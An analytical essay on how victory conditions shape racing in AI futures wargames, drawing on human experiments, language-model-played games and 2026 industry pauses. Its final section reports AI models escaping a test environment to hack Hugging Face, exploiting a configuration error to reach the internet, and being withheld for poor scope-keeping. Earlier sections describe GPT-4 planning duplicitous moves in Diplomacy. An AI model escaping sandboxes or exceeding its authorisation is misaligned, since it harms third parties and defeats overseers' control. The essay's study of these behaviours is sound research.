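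But a trailing player can also give up. In *Effects of reward distribution and performance feedback on competitive responding* (Schmitt, 1998), college students pressed buttons to earn money in two-person contests with live scores. The winner took all the money, the players split it 60/40, or each received a share proportional to their presses. Proportional shares kept students trying better than the other two rules did. Button pressing gave a student who was far behind no way to gamble on winning, whereas a trailing player in an AI futures game could steal a rival's model. Under a winner-take-all rule, trailing players may therefore turn to sabotage if the game allows it and lose interest otherwise.

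### Known and uncertain endings

Players may keep a promise because they care about the other side or because they want the other side to trust them next time. To separate these motives, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, compared single prisoner's dilemmas with fixed-length series. Players can't benefit from a reputation in a single game, so only something like altruism can explain cooperation there. In a fixed-length series, a player who cares only about reputation should cooperate early and stop near the end.

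Facilitators could judge treaties the same way. Keeping an agreement on the last turn is better evidence of a team's commitment than keeping one on the second, when the team still has a reputation to protect. In Intelligence Rising, teams made hasty agreements late in the game and often broke them before it ended, which suggests that reputation was much of the reason they kept their word earlier.

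*Facing the Grim Truth* describes an experiment with an uncertain ending in which it is unusually easy to calculate when to cooperate. People play against a robot that cooperates until they defect, then never cooperates again. After each round, the game continues with a known probability. With the experiment's payoffs, a player should cooperate only if this probability is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, a player can expect one more round on average, so the gain from one defection equals the loss from one round of punishment.

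In the earlier pact between two labs, a breach gains three points but loses two in each later turn. This pact needs a slightly longer future, averaging more than one and a half further turns, which requires a continuation probability above 60%. A facilitator who rolls a six-sided die after each turn and ends the game on a 1 or a 2 would just meet this condition, since the game then has a 67% chance of continuing.

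In a race, an uncertain ending also gives players a reason to be ahead at all times. With a known last turn, a careful team that is slightly behind can wait and catch up later. If the game might stop after any round, the current order might become final. A random ending helps to protect agreements, but it could make teams less willing to fall behind, even for one turn. The AI race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han had a random ending, and its participants still chose the unsafe option more than half the time.

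### The model behind the AI race experiment

That experiment grew out of a model by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*. Companies need W development steps to reach a large prize, B. Each step also brings a smaller benefit, b. A company that follows safety procedures pays a cost and moves at speed 1. One that ignores them avoids this cost and moves at a higher speed, s, but risks a setback that wipes out its earnings. The chance of a setback is p multiplied by the fraction of the time it ignores safety. A regulator may also catch an unsafe company, which then earns nothing for that round.

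Han and colleagues work out which strategies spread if players tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. The result depends on how close the prize is. In one of their examples, a prize of 10,000 is 100 steps away, so it is worth 100 per step, compared with an ordinary benefit of 4. If the same prize were a million steps away, it would be worth only 0.01 per step, and being first would hardly matter.

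When the prize is near, two thresholds decide the outcome. Two careful players share the prize after W rounds. Two reckless players also share it, but they get there s times as fast and keep it only with probability 1 − p. Measured per round, the careful pair do better if s(1 − p) is less than 1, which means that

p > 1 − 1/s.

For a single player, the choice looks different. Suppose the rival is equally likely to be careful or reckless. A careful player gets half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a reckless one. A reckless player gets the whole prize or half of it, again s times as fast and with the risk of a setback. Being careful is the better bet only if 3s(1 − p) is less than 1, which means that

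p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If recklessness makes a company 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds for the risk of a setback are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, all the companies race and are better off for it. Between 33% and 78%, they race even though all of them would do better if nobody did. Above 78%, the danger makes them careful. Han and colleagues report that the results hold when the companies share the harm from a setback and when there are more than two of them.

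Being first matters most when a game offers players a huge prize and six turns to reach it. Players should race less if the game is much longer and they can earn worthwhile things along the way, even if the prize and the victory condition stay the same.

### A race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for online studies. Some ran out of time and 27 failed a test on the rules, which left 338 in the main analysis. Each represented a company in a race against one other participant for "technological supremacy".

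In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. The choices also paid small amounts:

- If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit.
- If both chose Unsafe, each earned 2.
- If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.

The random ending described earlier gave the race an expected length of nine rounds. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players got 50 each. Throughout the race, the screen showed both players' last choices, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

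Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, and they then lost everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. For example, a player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in three of nine rounds and then won had a 20% chance of losing everything. The loser always kept their small earnings.

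### What the players stood to earn

The table shows the average earnings, in units, of a player who makes the same choice in every round.

| Player's choice | Rival's choice | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
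| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

With nine rounds, for example, two safe players each earn 9 units during the rounds and 50 from the shared prize. A lone unsafe player earns 21.6 during the rounds and 100 for winning, then has a 90%, 40% or 10% chance of keeping the total of 121.6.

At 10%, there is no dilemma, because racing earns more whatever the rival does and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. At 60%, the best choice is to match the rival, so two players can both stay safe if they trust each other but will both race if they don't. At 90%, playing safe is far better against a safe rival, but racing is still better against an unsafe one, by only 1.4 units.

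Players could also mix their choices, which makes racing more tempting than the table suggests. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds finishes half a step ahead and, because of the same sharp cutoff as in the Armstrong model, wins the whole prize. The player's risk of a setback is only a ninth of the maximum, so the expected payoff is 103 units when the maximum risk is 60% and 99.4 when it is 90%, compared with 59 for always playing Safe.

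At 90% risk, the best reply to a reckless rival is to lose on purpose. A player who chooses Safe in the first round and Unsafe in the other eight stays half a step behind and earns 16.6 units for certain, while the rival who wins can expect only 11.8. This works only because losers bear no risk. Finishing second would not protect a player in an AI futures game with a collective loss condition.

### What the players did

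Fernández Domingos and Han registered their two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but participants in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time from the second round on. They also expected a person's attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict unsafe choices, but it didn't.

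The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people weren't behaving as their model had predicted. In this group, 64% of choices were unsafe, a statistically significant difference from each of the other groups. But these participants took part in a separate wave, and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. In the main regressions, which control for nationality and other differences, the effect of maximum risk is no longer significant.

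The clearest other pattern the researchers found was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the fullest version of the main analysis, if a player had just chosen Safe, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next by about 1.8, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. In the preregistered analysis, which gives each group of players its own baseline, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both people were inclined to race anyway.

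The paper's title claim, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has weaker support. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each additional step behind multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.3. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis included each player's first choice, and not significant (p = 0.113) when it didn't. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with those in the lead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these analyses were exploratory and do not establish causes.

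The effect of falling behind, if it is real, could come from the payoffs rather than from fear or desperation. Unsafe pays 1.4 units more than Safe in every round, whatever the rival chooses. A player who expects to lose can collect that extra money without risking a setback.

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with four kinds of player. One always plays Safe, one always plays Unsafe, and the other two open with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. When players strongly favour whichever strategy earns most, unsafe play dominates at low and middling risk and almost disappears at high risk. The participants showed no such drop between 60% and 90% risk. The model fits them best when strategies spread almost regardless of what they earn, which suggests that many people followed habits or hunches more than payoffs.

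### Changing the prize and nothing else

All 338 people played for the same winner-take-all prize, so the experiment can't show how much of the racing the prize caused. The unsafe option also paid more in each round, and the instructions called the contest a race, so people might have chosen Unsafe more than half the time even without a prize for being ahead.

The experimenters could test this by changing only how the two players share the total prize of 100 units, keeping the 60% maximum risk, the steps and the screens the same. In one group, the winner would get everything. In another, the players would split the prize 60/40, and in a third, each would get 50 regardless of who finished first. The winner would bear the risk of a setback in all three groups.

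Based on the payoffs, splitting the prize should make a large difference. With a winner-take-all prize, a player whose rival always races earns 27.2 units by racing too and 5.4 by staying safe. With a 60/40 split, staying safe earns 45.4. A second prize of about 22 units would be enough to make staying safe the better reply. But at a maximum risk of 10%, even an equal split wouldn't stop people racing, because the round payoffs alone make racing worthwhile.

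A second prize would not always remove the incentive to play unsafe. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single unsafe round would still earn about 65.7 units with a 60/40 split, compared with 59 for staying safe. With an equal split, it would earn about 56.4, which is less than staying safe. If people respond to the payoffs, a 60/40 split should therefore stop all-out races but still leave some players using unsafe rounds near the end to get ahead.

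Adding two groups would make the experiment more useful for AI futures games. In one, a setback would wipe out both players' earnings, like a collective loss condition. In the other, both players would get 50 units, but the screen would still announce a winner. Being ahead would earn a player nothing extra, so any extra racing in this second group would come from the wish to win.

Such a study wouldn't have to be very large. Judging by how much individuals varied in the existing experiment, around 90 people per group should usually be enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points in unsafe choices, if each person's choices were independent. The study would need more people than that because paired players influence each other.

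Earlier experiments used parts of this design. Schmitt varied how contestants split their earnings but gave them no choice about safety. The thesis *Group loyalty, communication, and trust in a mixed-motive game* describes a prisoner's dilemma in which volunteers from two psychiatric wards of a veterans' hospital in Houston were randomly assigned to play either for a group reward or under a rule that gave an extra two dollars to whoever scored the most points. That rule is close to adding a victory condition to an existing game, but a prisoner's dilemma has no lead to defend and no risk that builds up over time. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing transparency, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns next. All of these could reduce racing, but testing them would not show the effect of the prize.

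### From a two-pound prize to expert role-play

The prize in the AI race was worth £2. Such a small prize weakens the experiment as evidence about governments, because participants may not have taken the race seriously. It is less of a problem when applying the results to AI futures games, whose players usually compete only for satisfaction.

Larger stakes don't reliably make people more cooperative. Messé, Bolt and Sawyer (1971), in *Nonstructural determinants of behavior in the replicated prisoner's dilemma game*, found that the size of the reward made no significant difference. Cooperation did increase when instructions were clearer and when participants came to earn money instead of research credit. They argued that earlier experiments with fewer than 50 rounds, which usually showed little cooperation, were poor models of real conflict. By that standard, an AI futures game with five or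 six turns and a complicated rulebook has a similar weakness, since some early hostility may come from players who don't yet understand the game.

*A Public Dilemma* analyses a television show in which contestants played a prisoner's dilemma for large sums in front of an audience. They cooperated 40% of the time, and those who had "earned" more of the money cooperated less. A player who has spent an afternoon building a company's lead might feel a similar claim to the prize. The contestants' promises were also a good guide to their choices. Players in the AI race experiment could communicate only through their choices, whereas people in an AI futures game spend much of their time negotiating. Players who can talk may therefore turn to unsafe development more slowly than those in the experiment did.

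Another reason for caution is that an unsafe winner in the laboratory harms only themselves, while one in an AI futures game can end the fictional world for everyone. Someone who would happily gamble with their own £2 may hesitate to do that in front of ten colleagues. On the other hand, a selfish player may be less careful with a shared risk than with a private one, because it is easier to leave to others.

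It isn't clear that experts would race less than Prolific participants. Participants who avoided risky gambles were no more careful in the race than others, so a cautious temperament may do little to prevent racing. Experts know more about how a ministry or an AI company works, but nobody could use such knowledge in the laboratory race.

The main obstacle to comparing victory conditions among experts in a real AI futures game is the small number of sessions. Players in the same session influence each other, so each session counts as roughly one observation, and the Intelligence Rising team took almost four years to run 43. If they had removed the victory conditions in a randomly chosen half of those sessions, they would very probably have detected a drop in the share of games with a race from 90% to 50%, but would more likely than not have missed a drop from 90% to 70%.

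## Games played by language models under different scoring rules

Researchers can get around this shortage of sessions by putting a language model in every seat. They can run a scenario many times, change one sentence about the goal and run it again. Nothing carries over from earlier runs unless the researcher supplies it, so the model can't come to treat the scenario as a puzzle, as experienced human players sometimes do.

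Repeated runs of one language model have a narrower use than repeated sessions with people. A hundred runs are more like a hundred games by the same player, so they give a precise picture of that model only, whereas sessions with a hundred groups of officials would show how much officials differ.

### How a model-played game works

In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that works with American intelligence agencies, built Snow Globe, a system for open-ended games, in which players can propose any action instead of picking from a list. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes its three types of agent. A control agent does the facilitator's job, collecting the players' responses and using a language model to decide what happens next. Player agents take the place of people, and team agents represent groups that have to agree on a response. A designer can also give each player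 a "persona", a written description of the character's outlook that works like a role brief.

A designer could test a victory condition by writing two versions of the players' brief and keeping everything else the same. If the control agent also reads that only one side can win, however, it may narrate a more hostile world, and the designer couldn't tell its influence from the players'. The three studies below avoid this problem by using ordinary computer code to work out the results of each move, but their players have to choose from fixed options.

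Personas work better in some models than in others. In *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, an account in the CIA's journal, Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025) report that personas can significantly change the course of a game. But Mistral 7B, a small model, often leaned towards negotiation even when its persona called for something else. The larger GPT-3.5 did so less. A designer who gave Mistral a ruthless persona and saw a peaceful game might wrongly conclude that personas don't matter.

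### Diplomacy without a winner

The board game Diplomacy has seven players, who represent European powers in the early twentieth century. They negotiate, form alliances and fight over 34 "supply centres", and the first to hold 18 wins. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, changed what the players are trying to achieve. At the end of each year, every country receives

welfare points = supply centres − military units

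and its final score is the total over all the years. The game ends on a fixed date, usually after ten years, and nobody wins. A country with five centres and one army earns four points that year, however well its neighbours do.

This score is absolute, but countries still have a reason to attack. A country loses a point by building an army. If the army captures an undefended centre the next year and then disbands, the country earns a point that year and every year afterwards. With five years left, the attacker gives up one point and gains five. Countries that disarm therefore need some way to punish an attacker.

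Mukobi and colleagues proved that, on a simplified map, all the countries can disarm early and stay at peace, provided that the others would retaliate against any country that rearmed. The earlier they disarm, the more points they all earn. The proof has an exception that is a version of the last-turn problem. If everyone disarms with exactly two years left in the game, a country may be able to rearm and profit before the others have time to respond.

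The models took centres from each other far less often under the new score than in the standard game. In the five welfare games the researchers examined closely, copies of GPT-4 occupied unclaimed centres, began to disband their armies and never rearmed. Attacking anyone never came up in their private reasoning. In the standard game, GPT-4 planned joint attacks on third countries and described its own aggressive moves as "defensive". One copy, playing England, decided to "play along with Germany for now" while preparing for a possible attack. Even so, these standard games had far less conflict than games between people.

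Mukobi and colleagues measured cooperation by the geometric mean of the countries' average points per year, which falls sharply if even one country does badly. GPT-4 came closest to the highest possible score of about 4.8. Claude 2.0 also did better than random moves, but many of the other models didn't. Allowing more rounds of messages generally raised the score.

The peace was easy to exploit. The researchers built a player that copied GPT-4 until the other countries had ten or fewer units in total or three years had passed. It then switched to a program trained to conquer territory in standard Diplomacy. Near the end, or once it held more than ten centres, it disarmed again and collected its points. A single such player could profit at the others' expense. The GPT-4 players often failed to defend themselves or organise a response, and kept attributing peaceful motives to the attacker long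 after the attacks began.

The scoring formula alone doesn't explain why the players disarmed, because the proof depends on countries punishing attackers and these players hardly tried to do so. Their instructions may have had a lot to do with it. The prompt for the welfare game told each model to maximise its own points without trying to have the most, and added that a country with strong alliances "might do well to actively disband some of your militaries". The prompt for the standard game left out this passage and stated no goal, so the model had to know from its training what winning meant. The two games differed in this advice as well as in their scoring and ending.

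Mukobi and colleagues tested changing the wording alone. One version renamed the points "Oppression Points" and described them as investment in controlling a country's citizens, but kept the arithmetic the same. Another removed the advice about balancing armies against points. These were two of eleven changes that the researchers tested on Claude Instant 1.2, the model with the lowest welfare score. None of the eleven versions did as well as random moves, so the tests can't show whether a friendlier name makes a competent player more peaceful.

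The researchers also discussed a scoring rule that might reduce conflict without mentioning welfare. Each country's score would be the square root of the number of centres it holds at the end. Going from four centres to five would add 0.24, while falling to three would subtract 0.27, so a war with even odds of winning or losing a centre wouldn't be worth fighting. The researchers expected players to take the unclaimed centres and then mostly sit still, which would be peaceful but would give them much less to negotiate about than disarmament does.

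### Nuclear crises with a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, and each model played one of these against a copy of itself. Every turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. The side that chose the more aggressive option gained territory, and it generally gained more when the gap between the two choices was bigger. A lead of 5 points on the territory scale won the game outright.

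Nine games were open-ended and could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, set by the scenario. If neither side had won by then, the side with more territory won. The wins in the table exclude games between copies of the same model, but the figures for nuclear use include them.

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won | Used nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
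|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | Never |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | Twice, both by accident |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | Once, by choice |

The accidents come from a rule that occasionally escalates a nuclear move beyond what the player intended. In both of GPT-5.2's cases, the model had chosen a drastic step short of all-out war.

The wins are limited evidence that deadlines matter. If deadlines made no difference, GPT-5.2's record would still swing this far in one direction or the other about 6% of the time, and so would Claude's. The change in how GPT-5.2 played is harder to attribute to chance. It used nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its deadline games. Its typical peak escalation rose from moving tactical nuclear weapons forward to somewhere between threatening cities and issuing a final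 warning. Claude's typical peak was a threat against cities in both kinds of game. The deadline therefore changed GPT-5.2's behaviour much more than Claude's, and Claude lost more games partly because its opponent had changed.

In a 12-turn game between Claude and GPT-5.2, the deadline pushed the trailing player to escalate. By turn 11, Claude led by 3.98 points and took GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won outright, a swing of about nine points within two turns. Rules that allow such a comeback give a player who is about to lose a strong incentive to escalate. A real government could hardly expect one threat to reverse almost all its losses.

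The score also leaves out the loss of cities and people in a nuclear exchange, although the exchange does wear down both sides' forces. The rules treat all-out war as mutual destruction only if both sides choose it on the same turn. Nuclear use in 95% of the games is therefore poor evidence of what these models would do if the score included deaths.

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Payne suggests that training may make models unwilling to concede, or that they may see any concession as disastrous for their reputation. A simpler explanation is that conceding gives up territory under these rules unless the opponent backs down at least as far. But the models weren't just maximising territory, since GPT-5.2 held back in the open-ended games under the same rules and lost all four that it played against other models.

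The two kinds of game differ in story as well as deadline, because each deadline belongs to a particular scenario. Players in one scenario read that the enemy is about to launch a nuclear attack and that success "requires decisive nuclear action", while in another they read that defeat would destroy the regime. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

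Two milder scenarios, a 15-turn contest for rare minerals and a 12-turn standoff over a strategic territory, include no warning that the losing state would cease to exist. GPT-5.2 won all four of its games in these scenarios, using nuclear weapons in both mineral games and at least threatening the enemy's cities in both standoffs. Alarming stories therefore can't fully explain its escalation, though the mineral scenario did include a warning that the winner would take everything. Running the same scenario with and without its deadline would be a much better test of the deadline's effect.

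### The laboratory race, replayed by models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the race that Fernández Domingos and Han, who also worked on this study, had run with people online. The two-player version has the same rules and payoffs as the human experiment.

Before interpreting the models' choices, the researchers tested whether they understood the game, using 41 questions about the rules, the current state of the race and the payoffs. A model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate its expected payoff. Giving models correct arithmetic sometimes changed their later choices, as did changing the required answer format. If a model can't work out what a score is worth, a change in its behaviour under a new score may be a reaction to the wording.

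Pham and colleagues found no strategy common to all seven models. Two models could choose Unsafe equally often overall but respond differently to a rival's last move or to falling behind. The models tended towards extreme policies, while people varied more. Replacing 300 participants with 300 copies of one model could therefore remove the differences between players that determine how many races happen.

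The study also varied the description of each company's executive. In one version, the executive believes that rival companies do better through mutual restraint; in another, that they can gain only at each other's expense. Because the payoffs stay the same, this comes close to changing enmity through the role brief alone. In races with three to five companies, the link between a company's position and its unsafe choices could depend on both the model and the description, so a brief that makes one model race when it falls behind may not have that effect on another.

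Adding companies to this race also reduces what each can earn. Two companies that both play safe earn 1 unit each per round. Five safe companies each lose 0.2, because they divide the same total benefit while each pays the full cost of safety. If all five play unsafe, each earns 0.8. A five-way tie for the 100-unit prize pays 20 units each, compared with 50 for a two-way tie. Extra unsafe play in a larger group could therefore be a response to lower earnings rather than to having more rivals. Pham and colleagues found that unsafe play didn't rise or fall steadily with group size, and they don't claim to have measured the effect of adding a competitor.

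They kept the winner-take-all prize throughout. With models, testing a split prize would need only a small change to the code and the instructions.

### Separating the score from the wording

A language model receives even a purely numerical scoring rule as text, so no experiment can completely separate the rule from its wording. A researcher can still change either the numbers or the wording while keeping the other the same. The main comparisons in these studies differ considerably in how close they come to doing this.

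| Comparison | What changes in the scoring | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard and Welfare Diplomacy | From one winner to a separate score for each country | The ending, the rules on disbanding armies, and the goal and advice in the prompt |
| Welfare Points and Oppression Points | Nothing | The name and meaning of the points |
| Open-ended and deadline crises | When territory decides the winner | The story and the stakes |
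| Three risk levels in the AI race | The winner's chance of losing everything | The risk figure in the prompt |
| Cooperative and adversarial executives in the AI race | Nothing | The executive's beliefs about rivals |

Models can take a phrase in their instructions literally. In several of the nuclear games, Claude justified escalation by saying that its scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". *AI Arms and Influence* counts this reasoning as strong support for the theory that rising powers seize their chances. But the phrase came from the instructions, so the reasoning mainly shows that Claude followed them. A human player might have dismissed the same sentence as scene-setting. A line such as "only the first company to reach AGI wins" may therefore affect models more than it would affect a room of officials.

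The influence of stories in the training data is harder to rule out. The leaders in the nuclear games closely resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev, and the models were presumably trained on a great deal of writing about both. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently with the same profiles, so the history can't have determined their choices. That is a fair point, but each model could still have drawn on a different part of the same literature. Comparing the two versions of Diplomacy raises a similar problem. People have written about betrayal in the standard game for decades, whereas the welfare version was new and had no experienced players to imitate, so some of the extra aggression in the standard game could come from GPT-4's training on accounts of how people play it.

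Results can also go out of date when a company releases a new model, although some habits seem to last. In an earlier set of prisoner's dilemma tournaments by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros, which covered nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini was ruthless and OpenAI's models were very cooperative. The newer versions behaved similarly in the open-ended nuclear games. But GPT-5.2 behaved differently under a deadline, so a researcher who had run only the open-ended games would have wrongly called it cautious.

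It isn't clear whether models play more or less aggressively than people. *AI Arms and Influence* cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models playing a US–China crisis were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. In standard Diplomacy, however, GPT-4 was much gentler than human players usually are. A designer therefore can't predict how much people would race by adjusting the amount of racing among models by a fixed percentage. Models are more useful for finding which rule affects play the most, so that the designer can use scarce sessions with experts to test that rule.

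## How game goals compare with what governments and companies pursue

Games alone can't show whether a race is artificial, even when people play them instead of language models. That depends on what a real president or chief executive would do in the same position, so the evidence has to come from outside the games. Some of it comes from scholars of international relations, who have argued since the 1980s about whether states care if a rival gains more than they do. Much of the rest comes from 2026, when the leading AI companies several times stopped work they could have continued.

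### Whether states mind a rival gaining more

Joseph Grieco, a political scientist, argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that states care how their gains compare with their rivals'. His opponents accepted that cooperation is harder without a world government, but thought international institutions could help states cooperate anyway. Grieco replied that they had misunderstood why it is hard. According to Knowt's study notes, *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, he reasoned that because no authority can stop one state from using force against another, each puts its own survival and independence first and watches how its capabilities compare with everyone else's. A state may therefore turn down a deal that would benefit it because the deal would benefit a rival more.

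A designer could express this as

score = own gain − k × (rival's gain − own gain)

where k is how much the gap bothers the player. Suppose an agreement to share safety research is worth 3 points to the United States and 5 to China. If k is 0, the American player scores 3 and signs. If k is 1, the score falls to 1, and if k is above 1.5 it is negative, so the player refuses.

Grieco called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they fear falling behind but have no particular need to pull further ahead. A scoring rule faithful to this view would subtract points when the rival gains more but add no bonus when the player does. The victory condition in Intelligence Rising, a lasting three-point lead, rewards getting ahead, and so does any rule under which only the winner scores. A designer can't justify either just by saying that states care about relative gains.

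Duncan Snidal and Robert Powell each modelled when such fears hinder cooperation, and the three men argued over the models in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Snidal's main result was that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. If each state's score is its own gain minus the average gain of the others, the American player in the example scores 3 − 5 = −2 when there are only two states, and refuses the deal. With five states, three of which stay out of the deal and gain nothing, the others' average gain is 1.25, so the American player scores 1.75 and signs. Each state outside the deal scores −2, which gives it a reason to join.

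Adding players reduces concern about relative gains only if the scoring rule compares each player with all the others. Intelligence Rising compares a team with the next highest one, so only the gap to the nearest rival counts, however many teams play. Most AI futures games also have just two governments, the case where Snidal's result does least to reduce that concern. Grieco thought Snidal had avoided the realists' arguments through his choice of assumptions, and Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns*, later argued that analyses of adding more states had relied on two inaccurate assumptions.

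Powell answered that a state has little reason to mind a rival's extra gains if the rival can't use them to attack. A game based on this view would score each player only on their own results and let the rules on conflict determine how dangerous a gap is. Suppose China's two-point advantage from the safety deal might let it coerce the United States later, and the United States would then lose 20 points. The American player should sign if the chance of that is below 15%. A treaty that protected both countries' independence could make the deal acceptable by lowering that chance. This fits the Intelligence Rising facilitators' impression that such treaties are often necessary for a good ending. Grieco called Powell's model constructive but said it left out other important reasons for states to care about relative gains. One might be that a country that has fallen behind gets worse terms in trade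 talks, even if nobody threatens war.

The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) shows why a simple game can't settle whether states pursue absolute or relative gains. In its prisoner's dilemma, two states that betray each other for three rounds end with −15 each, while two that cooperate end with −3 each. But a realist, who thinks states care about relative gains, can reply that the gap between the two states is zero either way.

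How competitive a government should be in an AI futures game therefore depends on what the AI in the game can do. If the AI gives its owner permanent military dominance, Powell's reasoning leads to almost the same behaviour as Grieco's, because a rival's lead can become a threat to a state's existence. A relative score is much harder to defend if the AI mostly makes offices more productive, so a designer who uses one is in effect assuming that AI brings military dominance.

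### Racing outside the games

The American government has said that it doesn't want to slow down on AI. Around the time of the September 2026 summit with China, which CBS News covered in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), President Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". His remarks to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November were more mixed. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, he called for caution and said that AI had some negative aspects, but added that the United States would not allow "globalist" regulation to stifle it.

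A government might oppose regulation without racing, either to please investors or because it dislikes international bodies. Export controls are better evidence that Washington cares about relative gains. Three days before Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres in other countries. Yet Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump also told Fox News the United States might let China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they were no longer the most advanced. His suggestion implies an intermediate k, since a government that cared only about the gap would never sell the chips and one that cared only about revenue would sell them now.

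In July 2026, senior people from several leading AI labs signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the American government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (quoted in Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The signatories faced this pressure without a victory condition, and their position was much like that of the firms in the Bueno de Mesquita model, which keep going because the others do.

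Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presents itself as one of the more cautious labs. In February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the Armstrong model, in which the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. It also fits Grieco's defensive state, because the condition is about not being overtaken.

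Even people who want a full stop add a condition of this kind. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the view of the AI Futures Project, which built the AI 2027 exercise. The project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. But if the talks fail and China seems determined to race, it would resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China". A player with that aim would want to stay ahead while going no faster than necessary. "Only the winner scores" also rewards a player for staying ahead, but it doesn't reward going slowly.

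### What companies stopped in 2026

Companies also held back, sometimes to their own disadvantage. OpenAI stopped some of its work twice and scrapped one release, and Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Its largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued |
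| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked |
| OpenAI, September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It scrapped this version | It released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later |
| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks | It plans to start in January if it is satisfied with progress on safety |

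The first of these pauses followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on products for customers continued during the pause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* mentions a further reason for it, early evidence that the coming Astra model might reach the level of hacking ability OpenAI classes as critical. OpenAI says meeting its new security standards "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

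In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and resumed training after fixing the flaws they found. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization".

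These decisions followed security incidents or worrying tests. Anthropic said in August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, also after incidents involving its models. But Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that no particular incident had prompted its six-week delay in November, and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he calls six weeks "substantial", because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six months to a year. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its American rivals, it gave up about half its lead.

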